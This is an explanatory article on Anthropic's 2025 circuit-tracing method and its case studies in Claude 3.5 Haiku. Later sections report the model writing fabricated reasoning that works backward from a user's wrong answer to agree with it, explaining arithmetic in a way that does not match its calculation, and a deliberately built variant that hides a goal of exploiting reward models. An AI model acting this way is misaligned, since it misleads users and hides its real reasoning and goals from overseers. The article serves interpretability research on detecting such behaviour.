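# Anthropic's "Circuit Tracing" team and its attribution graphs

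## The authors, the two papers and the ideas they built on

On 27 March 2025, a team of 27 researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, published two papers on how such models arrive at their answers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) presents a method for drawing the steps between a prompt and one word of output as a diagram, called an attribution graph. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Both papers belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers try to describe the computations inside neural networks in terms a person can follow.

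In both papers, the team investigates which internal steps lead a model from a prompt to its next word. Programmers don't write these steps; the model learns them in training, which adjusts its parameters until it predicts text well. Anthropic wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, its post on the two papers, that the learned strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first derive Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data. Both routes produce the same answer, so researchers have to examine the calculation in between to find out which one the model used.

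The word "biology" in the companion paper's title refers to a comparison between training and evolution. Evolution is simple in principle but has produced intricate organisms, and Lindsey and colleagues expect training algorithms, which are also simple, to produce equally intricate mechanisms. They liken their tools to a microscope and the units they pick out, called features, to cells. They warn readers not to take the cell comparison too literally, since biologists know what a cell is and the notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

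### The team and its readers

The two papers list the same 27 authors, with Anthropic as the only affiliation. The methods paper names eight core contributors: Emmanuel Ameisen, Joshua Batson, Brian Chen, Craig Citro, Wes Gurnee, Jack Lindsey, Adam Pearce and Nicholas L. Turner. On the companion paper, Lindsey is the lead contributor and the other seven are core contributors. Ameisen is listed first on the methods paper and Lindsey on the companion, and Batson is the corresponding author for both. Chris Olah is listed second to last and Batson last on both papers, where machine-learning papers usually place their senior authors. The other 18 authors are David Abrahams, Trenton Bricken, Shan Carter, Thomas Conerly, Hoagy Cunningham, Thomas Henighan, Basil Hosmer, Adam Jermyn, Andy Jones, Jonathan Marcus, Callum McDougall, Andrew Persic, Zhenyi Qi, Kelley Rivoire, Michael Sklar, Adly Templeton,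 T. Ben Thompson and Sam Zimmerman.

In their statements of contributions, the authors divide the work into methodology, infrastructure and tooling, the interactive interface for the graphs, case studies, writing and review, and support and leadership. Engineering is a large part of that list because both training the features and reading the graphs required it. The companion paper depends on a trained set of 30 million features, and to train sets of that kind the team had to spread the features over many accelerator chips, which combine their partial results at every training step. Even after the authors cut away the less important parts, a graph often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, too many to understand without purpose-built software.

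Colleagues outside the author list supplied some of the models studied. Anthropic's pretraining and finetuning teams provided Claude 3.5 Haiku and the small 18-layer model on which the methods paper mainly tests the technique. Sam Marks and Johannes Treutlein had built a model with a hidden goal, which became the subject of one case study.

The team published both papers on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, rather than in a journal. Before publication, 35 people commented on an early version, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, and several neuroscientists. Some of these readers knew the team well. Two months before the papers came out, Batson and Lindsey had co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of the field's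 unsolved problems, with at least six of them: Lee Sharkey, Bilal Chughtai, Arthur Conmy, Martin Wattenberg, Jeff Wu and Nanda. The survey lists Wu's affiliation as Anthropic. Specialists, some of them at rival laboratories, therefore gave the papers serious scrutiny, but no independent editor decided whether the evidence was good enough to publish. Outsiders could check more for themselves from 29 May 2025, when Anthropic released software for making the graphs, along with *Open source circuit tracing* (2025).

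### What happens inside a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. It computes a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next, based on the tokens so far. The software around the model picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each run is called a forward pass, and an attribution graph covers what happens within one pass.

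Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the standard design for language models. At each token position, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, or vector, called the residual stream. It begins as a representation of the token at that position. Each layer takes the current vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The final vector is therefore the sum of the token's initial representation and every layer's contribution. This matters later because researchers can separate the sum back into its parts.

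Attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers do the adding. Attention moves information between token positions. In the Dallas prompt, the model has to produce its answer at the last position, which holds "is", and attention is the only way for information about "Dallas" to get there. The attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much each position receives from each earlier one. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It passes the vector through a bank of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to it. Because of the nonlinearity, the effect of one input on a neuron's output, called its activation, can depend on the other inputs. This gives MLP layers much of their power and also makes them hard to analyse.

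### From neurons to features

In 2020 a group that included Olah and Carter tried to explain image-recognition networks neuron by neuron, in a series of articles called "Thread: Circuits" in the online journal Distill. They found neurons that appeared to stand for meaningful visual concepts and traced how those neurons fed into one another. Olah and his co-authors also gave the field its original definition of a circuit, which is a part of the network whose nodes are directions in the space of activations and whose edges are the weights between them. Later researchers have used the word more loosely, often for any group of components that matters for a task.

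This approach worked poorly on language models because most of their neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to many unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept across many of them. A neuron's strongest activations often fit a single description, but Ameisen and colleagues found that keeping only those and setting the weaker ones to zero damaged the model's behaviour significantly more than replacing the neurons with learned features.

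A feature, in this sense, is a unit that researchers obtain by training a second network on the activity of the first. The tool that made the idea popular is the sparse autoencoder, an application of dictionary learning, which neuroscientists had developed to analyse recordings from brains. Let **a** be the vector of activations at one point in the model. The autoencoder first computes a list of feature activities,

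f = ReLU(E·a + b),

where E is a learned matrix, b a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds the original vector as

â = D·f + c,

with another learned matrix D and offset c. Training minimises the squared error ‖a − â‖² plus a penalty on the total activity of the features. The list f is usually much longer than a, so the autoencoder has plenty of features to choose from, but the penalty makes it expensive to use many at once. What tends to come out is a large vocabulary of features of which only a few are active on any given text, and many of them match something a person can name. Researchers find the name by reading the passages on which a feature is most active, which leaves room for error.

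Anthropic's team took this up in 2023 with *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which they broke an MLP layer of 512 neurons in a very small model into more than 4,000 features, some of them specific to DNA sequences or legal language. Ten of the 27 people who wrote the 2025 papers had worked on it, going by the author list reprinted in the references of *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire. In 2024 Templeton, Conerly and others scaled the technique up to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Their best-known feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. For a short time Anthropic let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version in which the researchers held that feature at a high value, so that the bridge came up in answers to almost any question. The software developer Simon Willison (2025)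 introduced the two new papers as a follow-up to this research in his blog entry *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, which is named after Anthropic's own post.

### From features to circuits

The bridge experiment showed that a feature can influence what a model writes, but not how the model computes that feature or how one feature causes another. Sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to answering those questions because they decompose the model's state at a single point, not the computation between points. If a researcher trains one autoencoder on the input to an MLP layer and another on its output, the whole nonlinear layer still lies between the two sets of features.

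In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues use an example to show why a finding about one input does not support a general claim about the model. An experiment on one sentence may reveal that an input feature for Polish surnames is important for activating some output feature. On another sentence, an input feature for English surnames might activate that output feature instead, or the Polish feature might be active but have no effect.

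Their remedy was the transcoder, which Templeton and colleagues and, separately, Li and colleagues had proposed but not explored. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses a large number of features with a penalty on their activity, but it learns to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. It can therefore replace the layer, and researchers can study its features instead of the layer's neurons.

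Transcoders make the connections between features simple. Each transcoder feature adds a fixed direction to the residual stream when it is active, and each feature in a later layer responds to a fixed direction. The dot product of these directions gives the strength of the direct connection between the two features at the same token position. This strength depends only on the learned weights, so it is the same for every text. Multiplying it by the earlier feature's activity on a particular prompt gives that feature's direct contribution to the later one.

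Connections between different positions run through attention, which is also nonlinear. To handle this, Dunefsky and colleagues used work by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, who had observed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that an attention layer splits into a part that determines the attention pattern and a part that determines what information moves along it. Freezing the pattern at its values for one prompt makes the movement of information linear, so the contributions add up as before. However, the analysis then no longer covers why the model attended to one position and not to another.

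Ameisen and colleagues describe the core logic of their graphs as "essentially the same" as that of Dunefsky and colleagues, and note that Ge and colleagues had also used transcoders to compute graphs for single prompts. They added a way to merge redundant features, a pruning procedure that takes the whole graph into account, nodes that represent what the features fail to capture, and better tools for viewing the graphs.

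The idea of merging redundant features goes back to a research note from October 2024, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues). Information in the residual stream often persists from one layer to the next, so separate autoencoders at each layer find the same feature again and again. In the note's hypothetical example, three features that persist over a few layers are counted as thirteen, and most of the arrows joining them mean only that a feature is still there. The same step of a computation can also be spread over neighbouring layers that work more or less in parallel. A crosscoder deals with both problems by learning one set of features for many layers together.

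All six people who wrote the note also co-wrote the 2025 papers, and they asked readers to treat their results like a talk at a lab meeting. On the 18 layers of a research model, a crosscoder reconstructed the activations substantially better than separate autoencoders with the same total number of features. But it needed about twice as much training computation to reach the same score on the combined measure of error and sparsity. The authors also warned that when an analyst simplifies by jumping straight from a feature in layer 10 back to its origin in layer 1, the resulting account of cause and effect "likely differs from that of the underlying model".

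The same note reports the first experiments with cross-layer transcoders, whose features take their input at one layer and help reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. These transcoders could not capture what attention does, and Lindsey and colleagues listed several ways to address this. One was to hold the attention pattern fixed for each prompt, as Dunefsky and colleagues had done, and the team used this approach in the 2025 method. Another was to develop an interpretable replacement for the attention layers, which the team still listed as future work in March 2025.

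## How an attribution graph is built and how closely it matches the model

Ameisen and colleagues build their attribution graphs mainly from the features of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), though they note that per-layer transcoders or even the model's own neurons can replace it. After training one CLT for a model, researchers can draw a graph for any prompt.

### Training the cross-layer transcoder

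Let x_ℓ be the residual stream at layer ℓ for one token, and y_ℓ the output of the original model's MLP at that layer. The CLT first computes the activities of its features there:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ · x_ℓ)

E_ℓ is a learned encoder matrix. JumpReLU turns any value below a learned threshold into zero and leaves larger values unchanged. The CLT then estimates the MLP output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

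ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} · a_1 + D_{2→ℓ} · a_2 + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} · a_ℓ

Each feature therefore has one encoder vector but a separate decoder vector for every layer it contributes to. In a model with 18 MLP layers, a feature at layer 3 has 16 decoder vectors.

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

L_reconstruction = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖²

L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖d_{ℓ,i}‖ · a_{ℓ,i})

The reconstruction loss pushes the estimates towards the true MLP outputs. In the sparsity loss, d_{ℓ,i} stands for all the decoder vectors of feature i joined end to end, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the loss than a moderately active one, and the total approximates a count of active features. Without the factor ‖d_{ℓ,i}‖, training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the activities and lengthening the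 decoder vectors to compensate.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on their 18-layer research model, 18L, a third of the number they used for Claude 3.5 Haiku. To show outsiders how much compute this takes, they estimated that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. They estimated 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and three times the training data. *CLT-Forge* (2026) later reported training a CLT for the smaller Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 chip-hours, which is of the same order as the estimate for Gemma 2 2B.

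### From the replacement model to the graph

Researchers can use a trained CLT to build a replacement model, which keeps the original model's attention layers but substitutes the CLT's estimate for each MLP's output. An error at one layer changes the input to the next, so errors can build up.

The largest CLT for 18L gave the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than ordinary text because Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a substitute that differs from the original this often is a poor basis for explaining a particular prediction.

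For each prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model. They record the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model's run on that prompt and hold them fixed. At each layer and token position, they also add an error term equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's estimate. The local replacement model matches the original exactly by construction, so even a badly trained CLT would produce a match, with the error terms supplying most of the MLP output. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it.

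Fixing the attention patterns makes the movement of information between positions linear, as in the earlier method of Dunefsky and colleagues. Fixing the normalisation factors removes another nonlinearity. Before each layer uses the residual stream, the model divides it by a measure of the stream's size, so a change in one feature could otherwise rescale the contributions of all the others. Once these divisors are also constant, the only nonlinear step left is the threshold at each feature. Information moves between layers only through addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so doubling a feature's activity doubles its direct effect on any later feature.

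The graph has four kinds of node: active features, the tokens of the prompt, error nodes and possible output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

edge(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the activity of the source and w(s→t) is called the virtual weight. To obtain the virtual weight, the software follows the source's decoder vectors along every path through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns, and measures how well the result lines up with the target's encoder vector. A feature's total input, before the threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges.

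Take an invented example, in which a feature T receives three edges:

| Source | Activity | Virtual weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Feature 2 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Error node | – | – | −0.2 |
| **Total input to T** | | | **1.4** |

If T has a threshold of 0.3, it is active. If a researcher then reverses feature 1 from 2.0 to −2.0, its edge becomes −1.0, the total falls to −0.6, and T switches off. Setting feature 1 to zero instead would leave an input of 0.4, and T would stay on.

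### Pruning and grouping

About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune the graph, the team estimates how much each node influences the output along all direct and indirect paths.

The software first drops the signs of the edges and divides each one by the total going into its target. In the invented example, the three edges into T become shares of 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11. These shares form a matrix A. Multiplying A by itself gives the strength of all two-step paths, a further multiplication gives the three-step paths, and so on. The sum over all lengths is

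B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. If T supplies half of the input to the output token, feature 1 has an influence of 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.28 by that route. Because the calculation ignores signs, a feature that suppresses the answer can rank as high as one that promotes it.

By default, the software keeps the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for roughly 98% of the influence in the smaller graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much the graph still explains with a completeness score, the share of the input to important nodes that does not come from error nodes or pruned nodes. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", default pruning left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. Lighter pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness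 of 0.87.

Researchers then label the remaining features and combine those with similar roles into supernodes. For example, when a prompt contains the word "Digital", three features may respond to that word in different spellings and contexts. If only the word's first letter matters, researchers can treat the three as one. The team tried to automate this step, but no method produced all the groupings it needed, so the simplified diagrams in both papers depend on human judgement.

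### An acronym, step by step

Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the method on the name of a made-up organisation. 18L completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with the single token "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote the word's first letter in the right position. Those letter features support both a group of "say DAG" features and the output itself. Features that are active inside acronyms in general also raise the score of "DAG". "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it matters mainly by directing attention, which the graph cannot show.

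To test this account, the team changed features inside the original model. For each supernode, they reversed the activity of every feature in it and calculated the resulting MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers. They held the outputs at those values and let the later layers respond, with the attention patterns still fixed. This avoided adding the change separately at every layer, which could count it twice, since a change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change that the CLT assigns to layer 3.

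The results matched the graph. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its letter, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the group that promotes "DA". One group, for "A" in second position, had only a minor effect on the output until the researchers reversed it at five times its original strength. They often needed such large changes, probably because the features capture only part of each mechanism. For each group, they also reported the range of layers in which reversing it suppressed the answer most. The experiments therefore support the direction of the effects much better than their size.

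These interventions are also limited in what they can confirm. An edge from feature A to feature B measures how far A's decoder vectors push B, given fixed attention patterns. An intervention on A with the same attention patterns measures nearly the same thing. Ameisen and colleagues note that the two are guaranteed to agree if the intervention's range of layers ends where B takes its input. Effects beyond B are more informative because they pass through the original model's MLP layers, which may behave differently from the CLT. For example, if the graph shows A activating B, B activating C, and C raising a word's score, the researcher can suppress A and check whether C and the word's score respond.

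Interventions can also correct a mistaken label. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner describe two CLT features that both appeared to represent green and were active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature turned out to concern the numerical colour codes used in web design. When the researchers inhibited it and asked for the code for green, the model gave the code for blue.

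### How much of the model the features capture

The largest CLT for 18L had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 active features per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 active features. The case studies in the companion paper therefore used a less accurate CLT than most of the measurements in the methods paper did.

The average error can also hide large differences between layers. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Their best version left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, with 360 active features per token. When they allowed every layer the same number of active features, the unexplained share was 5–12% in the first few layers and over 40% in some of the middle ones. Ameisen and colleagues found the more abstract features in the middle layers,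 so a graph may be least complete in the layers where those features appear.

CLTs are more expensive than ordinary transcoders with the same number of features, and the main return is a simpler graph. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with graphs of two prompts, each drawn once with a CLT and once with per-layer transcoders, which contribute only to the layer they read from:

| Measure | Prompt | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
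|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen: | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | Examiner interviews are available via | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | Examiner interviews are available via | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt rather than to an error node. It is stricter than completeness because a single error node breaks a path. These figures describe single graphs, but CLTs also did better on average across a larger set of prompts.

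For the Copenhagen prompt, the graph built with per-layer transcoders contains a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT reduces the chain to features in layer 1, which makes the graph much easier to read. But the longer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other from layer to layer, and the CLT's graph omits this. If the original model works that way, the simpler graph is wrong about the mechanism.

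### Testing the graphs against the model

Ameisen and colleagues call the agreement between the two sets of steps mechanistic faithfulness. To test it on 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph, one at a time, and recorded how later features changed in the original model. The size of these changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph assigned. The graph is therefore a fairly good guide to which features matter to which others, although some of the correlation probably reflects the direct effects that agree almost automatically.

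In a more demanding test, the researchers made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, then compared how each model's whole internal state shifted. One layer later, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The disagreement grew with every further layer, more in the size of the shifts than in their direction. Long chains in a graph are therefore less reliable than short ones. Larger CLTs reconstructed the activations better but were, if anything, slightly less faithful in this test.

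### Whether transcoders learn the model's own mechanisms

That last result suggests that accuracy does not guarantee faithfulness. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how this can happen, using a simple task with a known solution. The original model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It needs only two neurons per number, one that passes on positive values and one that flips the sign of negative values. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned this solution.

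Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated input, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra feature that responded to this input and produced the whole answer at once. Training favours this shortcut because using one feature instead of three lowers the sparsity penalty. The output is still correct, but near the repeated input, the transcoder's first output depends on the second and third inputs, which have no effect on it in the original model.

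Olah's partial remedy was to add a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original layer's. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The penalty removed the memorising feature but left some others slightly distorted. Olah presented the work as preliminary and warned against demanding a perfect match in real models, since superposition probably blurs their Jacobians.

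Measurements on language models suggest that the problem also occurs outside toy models. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that on 18L the Jacobians of transcoders matched the original less well as the transcoders grew. The team's experimental alternative, in which each active unit applies a linear transformation to its input, matched better, and the match held up better as size increased. One reason is that a transcoder feature adds only one fixed direction, so a few active features can reproduce only a small part of a complicated Jacobian.

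Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for the features responsible for the match. In one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the original's. Features that closely copied a single neuron accounted for nearly all of that similarity, and the rest reached about 0.05 on their own. When the researchers retrained transcoders from different random starting points, most features did not recur, and those that did were mostly copies of neurons. This weakens the case for replacing neurons with learned features. However, a Jacobian describes only responses to very small changes, and the researchers did not test the larger interventions that Anthropic's team uses. Their main results also concern per-layer transcoders, and their evidence on CLTs is only preliminary.

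A more favourable result comes from a model whose correct units are known. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at once. Most of these neurons had a clear meaning. Transcoders, which learn a layer's computation, recovered the neurons' output vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.709, compared with 0.465 for sparse autoencoders, which learn only the layer's output. Recovery was still incomplete, even though the researchers gave the transcoder the correct number of units and the correct sparsity, which nobody knows for a commercial model.

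CLTs can also reproduce a model's outputs while missing its intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) demonstrated this weakness with a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) from four binary inputs, where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network's first layer computes the two XORs, and the second combines them. Per-layer transcoders recovered both steps. A CLT also reproduced every output perfectly, but it had no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table that mapped the inputs directly to the final answer.

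Lange and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined together. For one feature with N decoder vectors of equal length, that length grows with √N, whereas the penalty for N separate features would grow roughly with N. An early feature that is already active can therefore contribute to later layers while adding little to the penalty, so training favours early features that skip intermediate steps.

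The network has only 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table is unusually easy to learn. In larger models, the evidence is less direct. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on GPT-2 and found that the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later ones. Per-layer transcoders did not show this imbalance. They also compared CLT and per-layer graphs of Gemma 2 2B completing a passage of the MIT software licence with "sell". The CLT's graph suggested pure memorisation. The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing those features changed the output to "selling". The same intervention had a similar effect on an invented licence, which the model could not have memorised.

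This is good evidence that the verb features contribute to the model's answer, but it does not show that the rest of the per-layer graph is correct. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT could be right about this prompt and that the per-layer transcoders could have introduced steps the model does not use. To check, they propose blocking the effect of one layer on the next in the original model. If the model still gives the same answer, the layers may be adding to the same feature in parallel, as a CLT assumes. If the answer changes, the later layer depends on an intermediate result that the graph should include.

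## What the graphs showed in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and what they missed

In the companion paper, Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published case studies from that quarter and call them existence proofs. Each case study is evidence that a mechanism operates on a particular prompt, but much weaker evidence about how often it operates elsewhere.

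The team built most of the graphs with the 30-million-feature CLT and checked them with interventions. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results. They relied most on changes in the model's output.

### From Dallas to Austin

The graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" contains both possible routes to "Austin". On the longer route, features for "Dallas", and to a lesser extent features for "state", activate a group of features about Texas. In parallel, features for "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capital cities. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both raise the score of "Austin", partly directly and partly through "say Austin" features, which promote that word. The shorter route is an edge directly from the Dallas features to the "say Austin" features.

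When the researchers reversed the Dallas features, the Texas features switched off but the "say a capital" group hardly changed. The model still named a state capital, but the wrong one. Albany and Sacramento each had a probability of about a third. When the researchers reversed the "say a capital" group instead, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

The most convincing test was a swap. The team drew a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of California features where the Texas features had been. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, reversed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%. Lindsey and colleagues repeated the swap with features from four other prompts:

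| Features injected in place of Texas | Strength | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

If the model relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, replacing Texas with California would not produce "Sacramento", so the two-step route is real. The swap does not show how much the memorised link contributes to the normal answer, because the researchers pushed the Texas features to minus twice their usual activity instead of removing them. The places that are not US states also needed much larger injections, perhaps because their features fit less naturally into this mechanism.

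The model took a similar unstated step on a medical prompt. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances. In the graph, the patient's symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't name. When the researchers inhibited those features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile-duct disorder, the other diagnosis active in the graph.

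Some of these intermediate features also work across languages. The team gave the model the same unfinished sentence about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three, while separate features tracked the language of the answer. When the team replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model produced a suitable synonym in each language, although the team had to set the synonym features to six times their normal strength.

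### Rhymes and unfamiliar names

The researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break raised the probability of "habit" as the last word from 19% to 95%. It also changed the earlier words in the line, so that the model followed "His hunger was" with "a powerful habit". Lindsey and colleagues call this planning because the features for the last word influence the words before it.

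In a random sample of 25 poems, the team injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the same position, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of trials. This measures how well such features can control a line. It is less certain how often the model plans without interference, since the team found planning features in only about half of the poems it examined. In the others, the CLT may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned.

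Another case concerns hallucination, or making up facts. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku replies that it cannot find a sports figure of that name. In the graph, "can't answer" features receive input from features that are active in any dialogue with a user, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this default. When the user asks about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress it, and the model answers "Basketball".

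The interventions supported only part of this account. Activating the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a sport, apparently at random, but only at strengths far above the features' normal activity. Activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan prompt did not make the model decline to answer. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

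Even so, it offers a plausible explanation for why Claude 3.5 Haiku, without any intervention, credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper that other people wrote. Several of the known-name features were active on this prompt, though more weakly than for Jordan, and inhibiting them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The familiar name had apparently suppressed the model's default of declining, even though the model could not correctly name a paper he wrote.

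### Explanations that do not match the calculation

For the sum 36+59, the graph contains two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, with features for numbers that end in 6 and 9 leading to a feature for sums that end in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, and the model answers correctly.

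When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. They drew a graph for the answer in this longer conversation and found the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data but learns to calculate in a different way, so its explanation need not match its calculation.

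The model also used the last-digit path outside short sums. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active on tables of astronomical measurements and on academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. That year is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded, so its last digit comes from adding 6 and 9. Replacing the feature with one for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998.

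In another example, the model's written reasoning supported a user's mistake. The user asked for five times the cosine of 23423, rounded down, and mentioned having worked out the answer as 4. Claude 3.5 Haiku could not calculate this cosine directly, but it wrote out steps that gave the cosine as about 0.8, multiplied by 5 and confirmed the user's answer. The graph shows that the model got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by the 5 it was about to multiply by. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

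The researchers then changed the number in the user's hint, and the model adjusted its steps to end at the new number. When they replaced the cosine with the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, the graph contained a step that computed the root, and the model reached the correct answer regardless of the hint. This contrast is strong evidence that the model produced the two written calculations in different ways, even though they look alike. But the team chose the prompts with a clear hypothesis in mind, and the graph could not show why the model attended to the hint.

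### A model with a hidden goal

Concealed reasoning matters most if a model pursues a goal its developers don't know about. To study this, the team used a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks, Treutlein and others had built with a hidden goal. Its builders first trained it on invented documents about flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The documents claimed that reward models favour, among other things, recipes that contain chocolate and poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. The builders then trained the model to act on some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to act on biases left out of this second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of exploiting reward models.

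The team trained a separate CLT with 10 million features for this variant, using ordinary text and the invented documents but no dialogues. One feature represented the reward-model biases. It was active in all 100 short dialogues the researchers tried, whatever the subject, but in only 1 of 100 when they presented the same sentences as plain text. The exception was a request for a poem, which relates to one of the biases. Lindsey and colleagues infer that training had tied the biases to the model's role as an assistant.

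Inhibiting this feature and several related ones cut the probability of an extra verse about the poem from about 48% to 12%, so the features contribute to the behaviour. They mattered less to the model's habit of recommending chocolate, which depended more on other paths that were active for recipes in general. Training had apparently also built in that habit separately.

Unlike an auditor, the researchers knew about the hidden goal before they began. Lindsey and colleagues warn of "a very significant likelihood" that their method would miss a computation that matters for safety. An auditor who found nothing suspicious in a model's graphs would have only weak evidence that the model was safe.

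### Where the graphs fail

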